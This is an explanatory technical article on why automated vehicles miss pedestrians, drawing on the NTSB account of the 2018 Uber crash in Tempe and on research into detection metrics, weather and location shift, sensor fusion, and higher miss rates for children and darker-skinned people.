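# Pedestrian and object detection failures in automated driving: distribution shift, stale data and inadequate human fallback

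## How automated vehicles detect people and objects

An automated vehicle's software uses sensor readings to build a model of the surrounding road, including pedestrians, cyclists, other vehicles and obstacles. Engineers call this perception. The vehicle steers and brakes based on this model, so it may not respond to a person who is missing from the model or misclassified in it.

Driver assistance systems and automated driving systems (ADS) both rely on perception, but they require very different things of their users. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. An ADS, at Levels 3 to 5, performs the whole driving task. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the field's standard vocabulary, defines these levels.

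### One pedestrian, from sensor to brake

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle of Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the vehicle's data to determine how the software had classified her at each moment in the last seconds before impact. The case clearly shows the usual stages of the detection process, although newer designs may combine several of them in one neural network. It cannot be used to judge current systems, because the vehicle was a prototype and Uber later changed its software.

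An automated vehicle's cameras record shape and colour, which distinguishes a red light from a green one, but a single camera gives distance only indirectly. Lidar measures the distance to each reflecting point by timing the return of laser pulses. Radar does the same with radio waves and also measures speed well. The Uber vehicle carried one lidar unit with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars that reached up to 180 metres, and eleven cameras, and its software combined data from all three types of sensor.

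A detector, usually a deep neural network, then searches the sensor readings for objects. For a camera image, it outputs a list of candidates, each with a box around part of the image, a class label such as "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The network tends to draw several overlapping boxes around one person, so a clean-up step keeps the box with the highest score and drops its near-duplicates. The software also drops every candidate that scores below a set confidence threshold.

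In Tempe, the radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the vehicle was more than 100 metres away, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next three seconds, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", which meant an unknown object. The software changed the label to "bicycle" 2.6 seconds before impact and never labelled her a pedestrian.

The changing label caused errors in the next stage, tracking, which links the detections of one object over time to estimate its speed and likely path. Uber's software discarded the tracking history whenever the label changed, so each new label made the woman a new object with no past movement, and the software at first treated her as standing still.

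Path prediction then estimates where each object is going. The Uber system based this estimate on the object's track and a goal assigned by class. It assigned vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane the goal of continuing along that lane, and it assigned no goal to objects classed as "other". The woman's predicted path therefore alternated between standing still and travelling along the lane to the left of the test vehicle. If the software had consistently classed her as a pedestrian, it could have used her measured speed to predict that she would cross.

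The planner compares the predicted paths with the vehicle's own intended path and changes course or speed if they meet. The software first placed the woman partly in the vehicle's lane 1.5 seconds before impact, and the planner then plotted a course around her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, she was fully in the vehicle's path and there was no longer room to steer past her.

Uber capped the last step, automatic braking, at 7 m/s². When the system detected an emergency, it also held back the brakes for one second while it checked the hazard. Uber told investigators that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the vehicle brake or swerve violently for no reason. After the delay, if braking within the cap could no longer prevent the collision, the system only slowed the vehicle gently and sounded an alert. The vehicle hit the woman at 39 mph.

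### Counting misses and false alarms

The Tempe system's sensors registered an object in good time, but a test of pedestrian detection would have marked the woman as not found. Because the answer depends on the definition, researchers need fixed rules for what counts as detection. They start with images in which people have already drawn the correct box around every pedestrian.

The first rule defines when a detector's box matches a correct one. It uses intersection over union, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Identical boxes score 1 and boxes that do not overlap score 0. A match usually requires a score above 0.5. If two boxes are the same size and one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, they score exactly 0.5, which is just too low to match. A person with no matching box counts as a miss, while a box with no matching person, or a second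 box on a person already detected, counts as a false alarm.

Suppose a detector runs on 100 images that contain 50 pedestrians. The table gives hypothetical results at two confidence thresholds.

| Threshold | Found | Missed | False alarms | Detection rate | Precision | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 10 | 5 | 80% | 89% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 47 | 3 | 30 | 94% | 61% | 0.30 |

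The detection rate is the share of real pedestrians that the detector reports (40 of 50 in the first row), and the miss rate is the remainder. Precision is the share of reports that are correct (40 of 45). In the second row, the same network with a lower threshold finds seven more people but also raises 25 more false alarms. A detection rate therefore means little without the number of false alarms.

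Two summary scores cover the whole range of thresholds, and *From Handcrafted to Deep Features for Pedestrian Detection* (2020), a survey, describes both as widely used. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against detection rate, so that 1 is perfect. The log-average miss rate starts from the miss rates m₁ to m₉ at nine fixed levels of false alarms, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1 per image, and takes their geometric mean:

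exp[(ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9]

A lower score is better. If the nine miss rates fell from 40% at the strictest level to 8% at the loosest, the score would be about 18%.

A vehicle on the road, however, runs at a single detection threshold, which someone has to choose. A missed detection can kill someone, while a false alarm can make the vehicle brake hard for no reason with traffic close behind. If false alarms often cause hard braking, engineers will be tempted to damp the vehicle's response, as Uber's did. *Deep convolutional neural networks for pedestrian detection* (2015) treats 0.1 false alarms per image as a reasonable working point for a real system. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, that is one false alarm every second, which later stages have to filter out.

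The summary scores can also obscure how well detectors find nearby pedestrians, who matter most. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) trained 44 detectors of four designs on CityPersons, a standard set of street images. They divided the clearly visible pedestrians in the test images into 348 near ones, within about 22 metres, and 1,269 farther away. The usual benchmark score tracked performance on the distant group much more closely than on the near one.

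They also looked for the threshold at which each detector missed the fewest near pedestrians. Even at a threshold of 0.01, which accepts almost every detection, seven of the 44 detectors missed at least one near pedestrian, though the worst miss rate was only 0.29%, or one person in 348. Choosing thresholds this way also produced phantom detections, which are boxes with no pedestrian anywhere near them. The detector with the fewest still averaged 0.48 per image at its chosen threshold. No design was best on every measure, because that detector used the design with the worst average benchmark score, which also accounted for four of the seven detectors that missed a near pedestrian.

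These figures are for single images. A tracker can fill in an object that the detector misses in one image and discard a false detection that appears only once, so the vehicle as a whole may do better than its detector. The test images also came from the same collection as the training images, and a detector's counts can differ considerably under distribution shift, when the weather, light or city differs from the training data.

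### Who must act when the system fails

For safety, the useful difference between SAE levels is who has to act when something goes wrong, though the levels are often read as a scale of how advanced a vehicle is.

| Level | Who watches the road | Who acts when the system fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, at all times | The driver, at once and without waiting for a warning |
| 3 | The ADS | A person who is ready to drive, when the ADS asks or a fault is evident |
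| 4 | The ADS | The ADS itself |

Each system has an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, times and speeds its maker designed it for. A Level 3 feature might work only in slow motorway traffic, and a Level 4 taxi only within part of a city. When the vehicle is about to leave that domain, or a fault stops the system from driving reliably, it needs a fallback, in which either a person takes over or the vehicle brings itself to a stop. SAE International calls the stable, stopped state a minimal risk condition. The vehicle can reach it on the shoulder or in its lane, so the condition reduces risk but is not necessarily safe.

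At Level 3, the person does not have to supervise, and the automated driving system (ADS) must keep driving for at least several seconds after it alerts the person to take over. The ADS may be able to stop the vehicle by itself in some circumstances, but the design does not guarantee this in all of them. At Level 4, the design guarantees that the ADS can stop the vehicle by itself in all circumstances, and anyone on board is a passenger.

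The levels defined by SAE record what the manufacturer intended and do not measure what a system or a person will do. A Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for the fallback, and a Level 4 prototype remains Level 4 when a test operator sits at the wheel to supervise it.

Driverless vehicles can also receive remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere who, unlike a remote driver, does not steer or brake the vehicle in real time. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, recognises an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. Waymo operates driverless cars in several US cities, and its cars request this kind of help from remote staff. The company describes its fifth-generation system as Level 4, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving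 System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

### The distance needed to stop

Whoever acts, the vehicle keeps moving in the meantime. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the reaction time before the brakes take hold, and a the deceleration. The first term is the distance covered before braking and the second the distance covered during it. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², the vehicle travels 6.7 metres before it brakes and 12.8 metres while it brakes, about 19.5 metres in all.

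Every further second of delay adds 13.4 metres to the stopping distance. A slippery road can add more than that. For their 22-metre boundary, Feifel and colleagues assumed a friction coefficient of 0.3, which limits deceleration to about 2.9 m/s². On such a surface, the vehicle in the example would need about 37 metres to stop. Braking distance also grows with the square of speed, so at 45 mph on the good surface the total stopping distance is 39 metres.

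By these figures, the vehicle in Tempe had ample room to stop when its radar first detected the woman, as it was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph. When the software recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the vehicle was roughly 22 metres from her, based on its recorded speeds. Braking at 7 m/s² would have needed about 27 metres to stop it, but would still have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to below 20. Both estimates ignore the time brakes take to build up force.

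### From a perception error to a collision

Most perception errors cause no harm because the detector finds the missed person in the next image, the ADS detects that its sensors are unreliable and slows down, or a driver sees the pedestrian and brakes. Harm usually requires three successive failures: a perception error, a failure to notice it, and a fallback that does not work in time. A vehicle with faultless perception may still hit a person who steps out within its stopping distance, and a planner can mishandle an object that the detector identified correctly.

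In the Tempe crash, the software misclassified the woman and so mispredicted her path. It reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and gave no alert when it began to withhold braking. Its only alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The human operator, who was the fallback, had a television show streaming on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

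One cause can break several links at once, so the three failure rates cannot simply be multiplied. Darkness, for example, can hide a pedestrian from both the camera and the driver. Responsibility for the middle link, noticing the error, also depends on the level of automation. A Level 2 driver is supposed to notice the error unprompted. At Level 3, the ADS normally has to request a takeover, and at Level 4 it normally has to send a question to a remote assistant. It will do neither if it misses a pedestrian without registering any problem.

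## Changes in weather, light and location

A detector learns to find pedestrians from labelled examples, and it works best on scenes that resemble those examples. Distribution shift occurs when scenes differ from them, such as in fog, at night or after the operator expands to another city. It can make the detector miss a pedestrian whom a human driver would see easily.

### Three kinds of shift

Let x be a sensor reading, such as a camera image, and y the correct answer, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The probability of meeting a given pair splits in two ways:

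p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) defines each kind of shift by the factor that changes. The notation p(y | x) means the probability of the answer y given the reading x.

In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the probability of each label given an input, p(y | x), stays the same. One example is a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then used at night. A person produces different pixels in the dark, but the correct label is still "person".

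A detector is trained to have a low average error on the training data, so each kind of scene counts in proportion to how often it appears there. On the road, a scene x should count w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x) times as much, where p_use(x) and p_train(x) are its frequencies in use and in training. If fog appears in 1% of the training images and 20% of the images in use, errors in fog should count 20 times as much as they did in training. If the training data contain no fog, they cannot be used to estimate how the detector behaves in it.

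In a label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) stays the same. A vehicle that moves from a city centre to a quiet suburb meets fewer pedestrians, but they look much the same. The detector in the earlier example finds 40 of 50 pedestrians in 100 images and raises 5 false alarms, for a precision of 89%. If 100 suburban images contain 5 pedestrians, the same detector finds 4 and still raises about 5 false alarms, so its precision falls to 44%. Engineers may respond by raising the detection threshold, which makes the detector miss more pedestrians.

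In a concept shift, p(y | x) changes and p(x) stays the same. For example, a new labelling rule might move people on electric scooters from "pedestrian" to "rider". The street looks the same as before, but the detector's old classification is now wrong, and training on more images with the old labels will not correct it.

Moving a car to a new location usually changes several of these conditions at once. A car built for US roads and imported to the UK, another example from Hodge and colleagues, encounters different vehicles, weather and road layouts. Distribution shift can also occur inside the operational design domain, because the training data never cover all of it. A manufacturer can include light fog in the domain but still have too few foggy training images for the detector to work reliably in it.

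### From fog to a missed pedestrian

Fog scatters light on its way to the camera. A common model gives the brightness of a pixel as

I = J e^(−βd) + A (1 − e^(−βd))

where J is the brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the fog itself, d the distance and β the density of the fog. The first term fades with distance, and the second replaces it with grey. With β at 0.02 per metre, a person can see about 150 metres, and a pedestrian 50 metres away keeps 37% of their contrast with the background.

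The network's first layers respond to edges and textures, and these responses weaken as contrast falls. Later layers combine them into larger patterns, such as legs and a torso. The last layer reduces these patterns to a number z and often converts it to a score with 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Suppose a pedestrian in clear air produces a z of 2, which gives a score of 0.88. If fog weakens the patterns until z is −1, the score falls to 0.27. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 then discards the detection, so it never reaches the tracker.

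Darkness, glare and rain damage the image in other ways, but the effects pass through the same layers. In the dark, the camera collects less light, so random noise makes up more of each pixel's value. Low sun or oncoming headlights can push a region of the image to maximum brightness. Raindrops on the lens bend light and smear part of the image, and a wet road adds reflections.

Some of this damage destroys information rather than just making it unfamiliar. For example, a camera might record brightness in 256 steps, with a pedestrian who differs from the background by 40 steps in clear air. At 50 metres in the same fog, the difference is about 15 steps. The outline is still in the image, and a network trained on foggy images could use it. At 200 metres the difference is less than one step, and rounding removes most of it. Glare can remove the difference at any distance if the pedestrian and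 the background both reach maximum brightness.

No training can recover lost information. The data processing inequality expresses the limit:

I(y; g(x)) ≤ I(y; x)

where I(y; x) is the information that the reading x carries about the answer y, and g is any later processing. Only another reading can help, from a different sensor or an earlier moment.

The size of a change to an image is a poor predictor of how much it harms detection. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) compared the two for 15 kinds of artificial image damage. Fog and brightness changes altered the whole image but left local shapes intact, and the detector performed comparatively well. Impulse noise altered only a few pixels but drastically reduced its performance, so a detector can fail on an image that looks fine to an engineer.

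### Detectors tested in another city

Researchers measure the effect of location by training a detector on one set of street images and testing it on another. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) did this with the Caltech dataset, filmed from a car in Los Angeles, and CityPersons, which covers 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries. The table gives each detector's log-average miss rate, in per cent, for pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. BGCNet and CSP are specialised pedestrian detectors, and the other two are general object detectors.

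| Detector | CityPersons, trained on CityPersons | CityPersons, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on Caltech | Caltech, trained on CityPersons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGCNet | 8.8 | 41.4 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| CSP | 11.0 | 43.7 | 5.0 | 12.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 16.4 | 40.8 | 9.7 | 11.8 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 11.2 | 36.5 | 6.2 | 8.8 |

Part of the jump from 8.8% to 41.4% comes from the lack of variety in the Caltech data, which show only 1,273 different people, compared with more than 19,000 in the CityPersons training images. But that cannot explain why BGCNet missed more than twice as many pedestrians on Caltech after training on the more varied CityPersons data as it did after training on Caltech itself.

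The detectors' ranking also changed between datasets. BGCNet had less than half the miss rate of Faster R-CNN when both were trained and tested on Caltech, but Faster R-CNN did slightly better when both were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Hasan and colleagues attribute this to design choices, such as fixed box proportions, that suit one benchmark but transfer badly. A top score on a familiar benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a detector will perform well in a new city.

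They also tested Cascade R-CNN on EuroCity Persons, a larger set from 31 European cities. Its miss rate was 6.9% after training on that set and 17.4% after training on CityPersons. For pedestrians only 50 to 75 pixels tall, who are usually farther away, the rates were 12.6% and 40.5%. *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), a follow-up study, notes that both sets come from the same part of the world and were recorded with similar cameras in similar positions. A detector can evidently lose accuracy without a dramatic change of scene.

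Confidence scores can also shift between places, which changes how many pedestrians a fixed threshold discards. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, ran one unchanged detector, YOLOv8s, on two driving video datasets, PIE and JAAD, using a sample of 6,000 pedestrian appearances from each. At a threshold of 0.001, which accepts almost any detection, the detector matched 4,386 of them in PIE and 4,747 in JAAD.

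The weakest third of those matches scored below 0.284 in PIE and below 0.164 in JAAD, so a threshold of 0.284 would discard a third of the matched pedestrians in PIE and more than a third in JAAD. In PIE it would leave about 2,900 of the original 6,000. These counts are probably worse than a production vehicle's, because the detector was trained on general photographs and the test shrank each image to a third of its width. That reduced a pedestrian 30 pixels tall to about 10.

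### Cameras in bad weather and at night

The experiments by Michaelis and colleagues also help distinguish lost information from unfamiliar information. They trained Faster R-CNN on Cityscapes, a set of street images in clear conditions, and tested it on copies of Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths. They then repeated the training with an added copy of each training image that had the textures of a randomly chosen painting. These copies kept the shapes and labels but changed everything else.

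The tests in real conditions used BDD100K, a large set of driving videos. One detector trained on clear-weather images and another on daytime images. The table gives average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. This measure covers all object classes and requires tighter boxes than the usual 0.5 overlap, so the values are low even in good conditions.

| Test images | Standard training | With painted copies |
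|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, undamaged | 36.4 | 36.3 |
| Cityscapes, 15 kinds of damage | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, thickest synthetic fog | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, clear weather | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| BDD100K, rain | 27.6 | 28.0 |
| BDD100K, snow | 23.6 | 24.2 |
| BDD100K, day | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| BDD100K, night | 21.5 | 22.5 |

The thickest fog, which has the same density as in the worked example, lowered the standard detector's score by 17.7 points. Training on the painted copies recovered 7.5 of those points, though the copies contained no fog. At least two fifths of the loss therefore came from unfamiliar appearance, because a differently trained network could still use the information in the image.

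The benefit was much smaller in real conditions, at 0.6 points in snow and 1.0 at night. Rain had hardly any effect, but many of the "rainy" images show only a wet road. Gains on artificially damaged images may therefore overstate the gains in a real snowstorm. The detectors also date from 2019, and stronger networks of that time were already less affected by damage. On a set of everyday photographs, the best one kept 65% of its normal score when the images were damaged, compared with 50% for the basic Faster R-CNN.

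### How lidar and radar degrade

Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness barely affects it. Fog affects it more, because the droplets are larger than the pulses' wavelength of about a thousandth of a millimetre and scatter them. The light passes through the fog on the way out and again on the way back, which weakens it by a factor of about e^(−2βd). At 50 metres in the fog of the earlier example, only 14% of the usual signal returns. A pedestrian who would return dozens of points in clear air may return only a handful. Droplets close to the sensor also reflect some of the pulse, which creates false points.

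Automotive radar uses waves about four millimetres long, which pass through fog, rain and snow with little loss. *DinoRADE* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) describes radar's performance as constant across bad weather. However, its angular resolution is low. A radar that resolves one degree cannot separate two objects less than about 0.9 metres apart at 50 metres, so a pedestrian beside a parked car may merge with it. Standard processing also reduces the signal to a sparse set of points, with only a few on each pedestrian. Radar's speed readings help distinguish a walking person from the car, because swinging arms and legs leave a recognisable pattern.

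Palladin, Dietze and colleagues (2025), in *SAMFusion*, compared sensors on nearly 2,000 test scenes from northern Europe. Their detector adds radar and a gated camera to the usual colour camera and lidar. A gated camera sends out a flash of near-infrared light and opens its shutter after a short delay, which excludes the glare from nearby fog. The table gives average precision for pedestrians by distance.

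| Detector | Sensors | Day, 0–30 m | Day, 50–80 m | Night, 0–30 m | Night, 50–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3D-RPN | One camera | 26.2 | 9.8 | 25.1 | 2.1 |
| SECOND | Lidar | 70.8 | 19.3 | 69.0 | 14.6 |
| MVXNet | Camera and lidar | 74.5 | 29.8 | 74.2 | 23.2 |
| SAMFusion | Camera, gated camera, lidar and radar | 80.1 | 40.2 | 75.5 | 27.1 |

The single camera scored badly partly because the test required a position in three dimensions. At night its long-range score fell by about four fifths, while the lidar's fell by a quarter. Even the best system was weak at 50 to 80 metres. The test was lenient, since it accepted a predicted box whose overlap with the correct box was only a tenth of the two boxes' combined volume.

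### What combining sensors adds

Fusion, which combines data from several sensors in one detector, helps most at long range. Palladin and colleagues tested four camera-and-lidar detectors in fog. The best scored 79.3 for pedestrians within 30 metres and 17.1 at 50 to 80 metres, while SAMFusion scored 83.2 and 34.3. In snow, the scores at 50 to 80 metres were 25.8 and 41.5 respectively.

Long-range detection matters most when the road is slippery. With the low friction Feifel and colleagues assumed and a reaction time of half a second, a vehicle at 45 mph needs about 80 metres to stop. The benefit in these tests is therefore at distances where such a vehicle would need to start braking.

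SAMFusion did slightly better in snow than on the daytime scenes, but this does not show that snow makes detection easier, because the snowy and foggy test scenes are simpler and contain fewer road users. Detectors can therefore be compared fairly only in the same weather. Differences in network design also account for part of SAMFusion's lead.

To isolate each sensor's effect, Palladin and colleagues added sensors one at a time to a single design. For pedestrians at 50 to 80 metres, adding radar to a camera and lidar raised the score from 28.6 to 35.0 by day but only from 20.8 to 21.0 at night, so it did little to offset the camera's weakness in the dark. Also adding the gated camera, which supplies its own light, raised the night score to 26.9.

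Lidar remains useful in bad weather even though its signal degrades. Using K-Radar, a set of Korean driving scenes in seven kinds of weather, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, added lidar to a detector that used a camera and radar. The detector's average precision for cars in bird's-eye view rose from 66.3 to 87.1 in fog and from 40.4 to 49.1 in heavy snow.

Adding a sensor can also make detection worse. Park and colleagues added a camera to two detectors that used lidar and radar, and grouped the scenes by how clear the camera's view was. When snow, rain or fog covered the whole lens, the images contained no useful information, and adding the camera lowered the first detector's score from 59.0 to 55.6 and the second's from 38.8 to 25.4. The networks had learned to rely on image features and still used them when those features were noise.

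Their remedy estimates a reliability R between 0 and 1 for each part of the image and scales the camera's features F accordingly:

F′ = F × (0.2 + 0.8 R)

A fully unreliable region keeps a fifth of its influence. The estimate was trained on whole scenes labelled as clean, partly blocked or fully blocked. The network learned to compare the camera's features with those from lidar and radar, since the two sets should agree when the view is clear.

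With this weighting, the scores with the camera fully blocked returned to 59.0 and 38.4, almost the same as without a camera. With the camera partly blocked, the first detector scored 82.1, compared with 78.4 for lidar and radar alone. In clear conditions it scored 80.4, about a point below the version that gave the camera full weight, although it did better on a stricter three-dimensional measure. When the network learned the weights from detection errors alone, without the explicit labels, the first detector's overall score dropped from 78.6 to 76.4.

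These results are for cars, which reflect far more lidar and radar energy than people do. Most work on K-Radar reports only vehicles, as Leitgeb and colleagues observe, so there is much less evidence on pedestrians in severe weather. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) also describes systematic weather tests of established fusion detectors as limited. BEVFusion's own results give reason for caution, because in Palladin and colleagues' daytime tests it scored 8.9 for distant pedestrians using both camera and lidar, less than half the score of the detector that used lidar alone.

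### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is broader training data. *CityPersons* (2017), which introduced the dataset of that name, reported that two quite different detectors had lower average miss rates across several test sets when trained on its larger and more varied images. Hasan and colleagues trained Cascade R-CNN first on 90,000 images from streets and surveillance cameras, then on EuroCity Persons. Its miss rate on CityPersons was 9.7%, compared with 11.2% for the same detector trained on CityPersons itself.

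The order of training affected the result. Mixing those images with a third collection and training on everything at once gave a miss rate of 10.9%. A large number of images did not make up for less relevant ones either. A detector trained only on CrowdHuman, a collection of crowd photographs from the web, missed 15.1%. For pedestrians with a third or more of the body hidden, the best sequence still missed 37.7%, no improvement on the 37.0% from training on CityPersons. Adding street images to the training data does not reveal the parts of a body hidden from the camera. People and objects that are rare in every collection are a further problem.

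Small networks, which suit the limited computers in a vehicle, may need this variety more. With MobileNet, a small network, the miss rate on CityPersons was 12.0% after training on CityPersons itself but 19.1% after training on EuroCity Persons alone. Training on the street and surveillance images before EuroCity Persons lowered it to 11.4%.

Engineers can also add variety by altering existing images, as with the painted copies, but this augmentation can reduce performance on unaltered images. Training on painted images alone cut the score on undamaged Cityscapes images from 36.4 to 28.5. Training on both originals and painted copies avoided nearly all of that loss on street scenes, but the score on everyday photographs still fell from 36.3 to 34.6. Vehicles drive mostly in ordinary conditions, so a small loss there could outweigh a larger gain in rare weather.

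Adding computed fog, rain or snow to clear recordings targets bad weather more directly. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs each clear lidar scan in the training set with one corrupted copy, using one of six types of corruption at the second-highest strength. The average precision of one pedestrian detector, PointRCNN, fell slightly under corruption, from 4.19 to 3.87. Both values are too low for the detector to be of much use, but an average gain across detectors and classes can evidently hide a loss for pedestrians.

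That study tests on the same six types of corruption, so it cannot show what happens in weather that nobody simulated. Its training may not help there, since Michaelis and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which training an image classifier on one kind of distortion did not help with others. *RESBev* (2026) uses a more demanding design for models that build a map of the road seen from above. It includes fog, brightness changes and lost frames in training, and adds snow, darkness, noise and camera failure only in the tests. A manufacturer that wants evidence about unexpected weather needs to test on conditions left out of training.

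Domain adaptation uses unlabelled recordings from the new conditions, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. In one common method, a second network tries to tell from the detector's features whether an image came from the old conditions or the new. The detector trains to find objects in the labelled images and, at the same time, to make that distinction impossible:

minimise L_detection − λ L_domain

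Here L_domain is the error that the second network is trained to reduce, and λ sets the balance. If the training works, a pedestrian in fog produces nearly the same features as one in clear air, and the rest of the detector needs no change.

The method suits covariate shift but can fail under label shift. Suppose half of the old images contain pedestrians, but only a tenth of the new ones do. To make the two sets of features indistinguishable, the network may have to give some empty scenes the features of a pedestrian. In another approach, self-training, the detector labels the new images and then learns from its most confident predictions. Any pedestrian it misses is treated as background, so the next round of training can teach it to keep missing similar people.

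Test-time adaptation adjusts the network during the drive. Many networks subtract a mean μ from each feature and divide by a spread σ, both fixed in training. In fog, the features occupy a narrower range, and recalculating μ and σ from recent images can bring them back to the range seen in training. However, recent images may be a poor sample. After waiting behind a white lorry for a minute, a vehicle could set off with μ and σ calculated mostly from images of the lorry. If the software also updates the network's weights, errors can accumulate, and the maker will not have tested the resulting network.

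*GramLoop* (2026) avoids that last difficulty by refining the features in a loop while keeping every weight fixed. Its object detection tests use everyday photographs with 15 types of artificial damage and 6,782 images from six naturally different visual styles. The tests also pair each altered condition with its ordinary version, which reveals any loss of performance in normal conditions. However, everyday photographs differ greatly from images of a dark road in the rain, and the method's usefulness in a vehicle would also depend on how much each loop delays braking.

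## People and objects rare in the training data

A detector can fail on an unusual person or object even in clear daylight and in a familiar city. Rare cases barely affect an average score, so a manufacturer can overlook these failures.

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 pedestrians, a detector finds 98% of the 990 ordinary ones and 60% of the 10 rare ones, for an overall detection rate of 97.6%. If it missed all ten rare pedestrians, the rate would still be 97.0%. Raising the rate for ordinary pedestrians to 98.5% would add about five detections, while finding every rare pedestrian would add only four. Training also favors ordinary pedestrians, because it minimizes average error.

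Ten people are also too few to measure a detection rate well. If a detector finds six of the ten, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 88%. Measuring a rate near 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 people. If the group makes up 1% of pedestrians, finding that many means labelling about 37,000 pedestrians.

More data may not be enough, though. Hodge and colleagues write that a network might fail on a traffic sign within its operational design domain because the sign appears in too few training images. It might also fail because engineers chose the training settings that gave the best overall score, and those settings can leave one sign unlearned.

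### Children

*Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) contains the largest comparison of age groups. The researchers ran eight detectors on 8,311 images from CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, and labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children, all at least 50 pixels tall and mostly unobstructed. A revised version, *Bias Behind the Wheel*, appeared in a journal in 2025 with different results for some detectors.

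In the revised version, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults, and every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. The table shows results for four of the detectors. The adult figures come from a random sample of 80% of the adults, which Li and colleagues drew as a check.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
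| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| YOLOX | 12.7% | 42.5% | 3.3 |
| MGAN | 33.2% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.4% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults of the four detectors but had the largest relative gap between adults and children. A manufacturer that chose it for its low average miss rate would choose well for both groups, but the detector would still be five times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

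Li and colleagues also repeated the comparison with as few as 20% of the adults, and the gap remained, so the large number of adults in the test did not cause it. Because they did not retrain the detectors, this check cannot show whether more children in the training data would help. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which proposes a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that standard datasets lack age labels and often fail to show young people in varied conditions.

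Size is the main competing explanation. Children tend to have smaller boxes than adults, and so do the pedestrians that detectors miss. A person's height in the image is

h = fH/d

where H is the person's real height, d the distance and f the camera's focal length in pixels. With an f of 2,000, an adult 1.7 metres tall reaches 50 pixels at 68 metres, and a child 1.1 metres tall reaches it at 44 metres. At 30 mph, the vehicle takes 1.8 seconds to cover the difference.

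Size may therefore explain the gap, but the gap is still a danger because children on the road really are smaller. To decide whether to collect more images of children, an engineer should compare children and adults who are equally tall in the image, and to estimate the danger, compare them at equal distance. Li and colleagues published neither comparison.

The effect of darkness is less clear. The 2023 version reported that the gap between children and adults grew from 22 points by day to 27 at night. All of that growth came from the four general object detectors, whose results changed in the revision. For the four specialised pedestrian detectors, the gap was about 20 points by day and 18 at night. These detectors missed about 80% of children at night, but the night images contained only 71 children.

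### Skin tone

The evidence on skin tone is weaker than the evidence on age. *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection* (Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern, 2019) divided large, clearly visible pedestrians in BDD100K into two groups with the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to classify how easily skin burns. The test images contained 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people. The table gives the average precision of eight versions of two detectors, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN.

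| Overlap required for a match | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |
| 0.75 | 67.1 | 55.9 |

The groups scored almost the same at the usual overlap threshold of 0.5. The large gap appeared only at 0.75, where a box of the correct size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a seventh of its width, or about 7 centimetres for a person half a metre wide. The detectors evidently found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people.

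Wilson and colleagues tested whether occlusion or darkness explained the detection gap between lighter-skinned and darker-skinned people. Removing partly hidden people slightly widened the gap at the stricter overlap threshold, from 11.2 to 12.5 points, so occlusion did not cause it. Darkness did not explain it either, because one detector scored higher for darker-skinned people at night, though that result comes from only 15 darker-skinned people. They estimated that confirming a true gap of five points would take about 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people.

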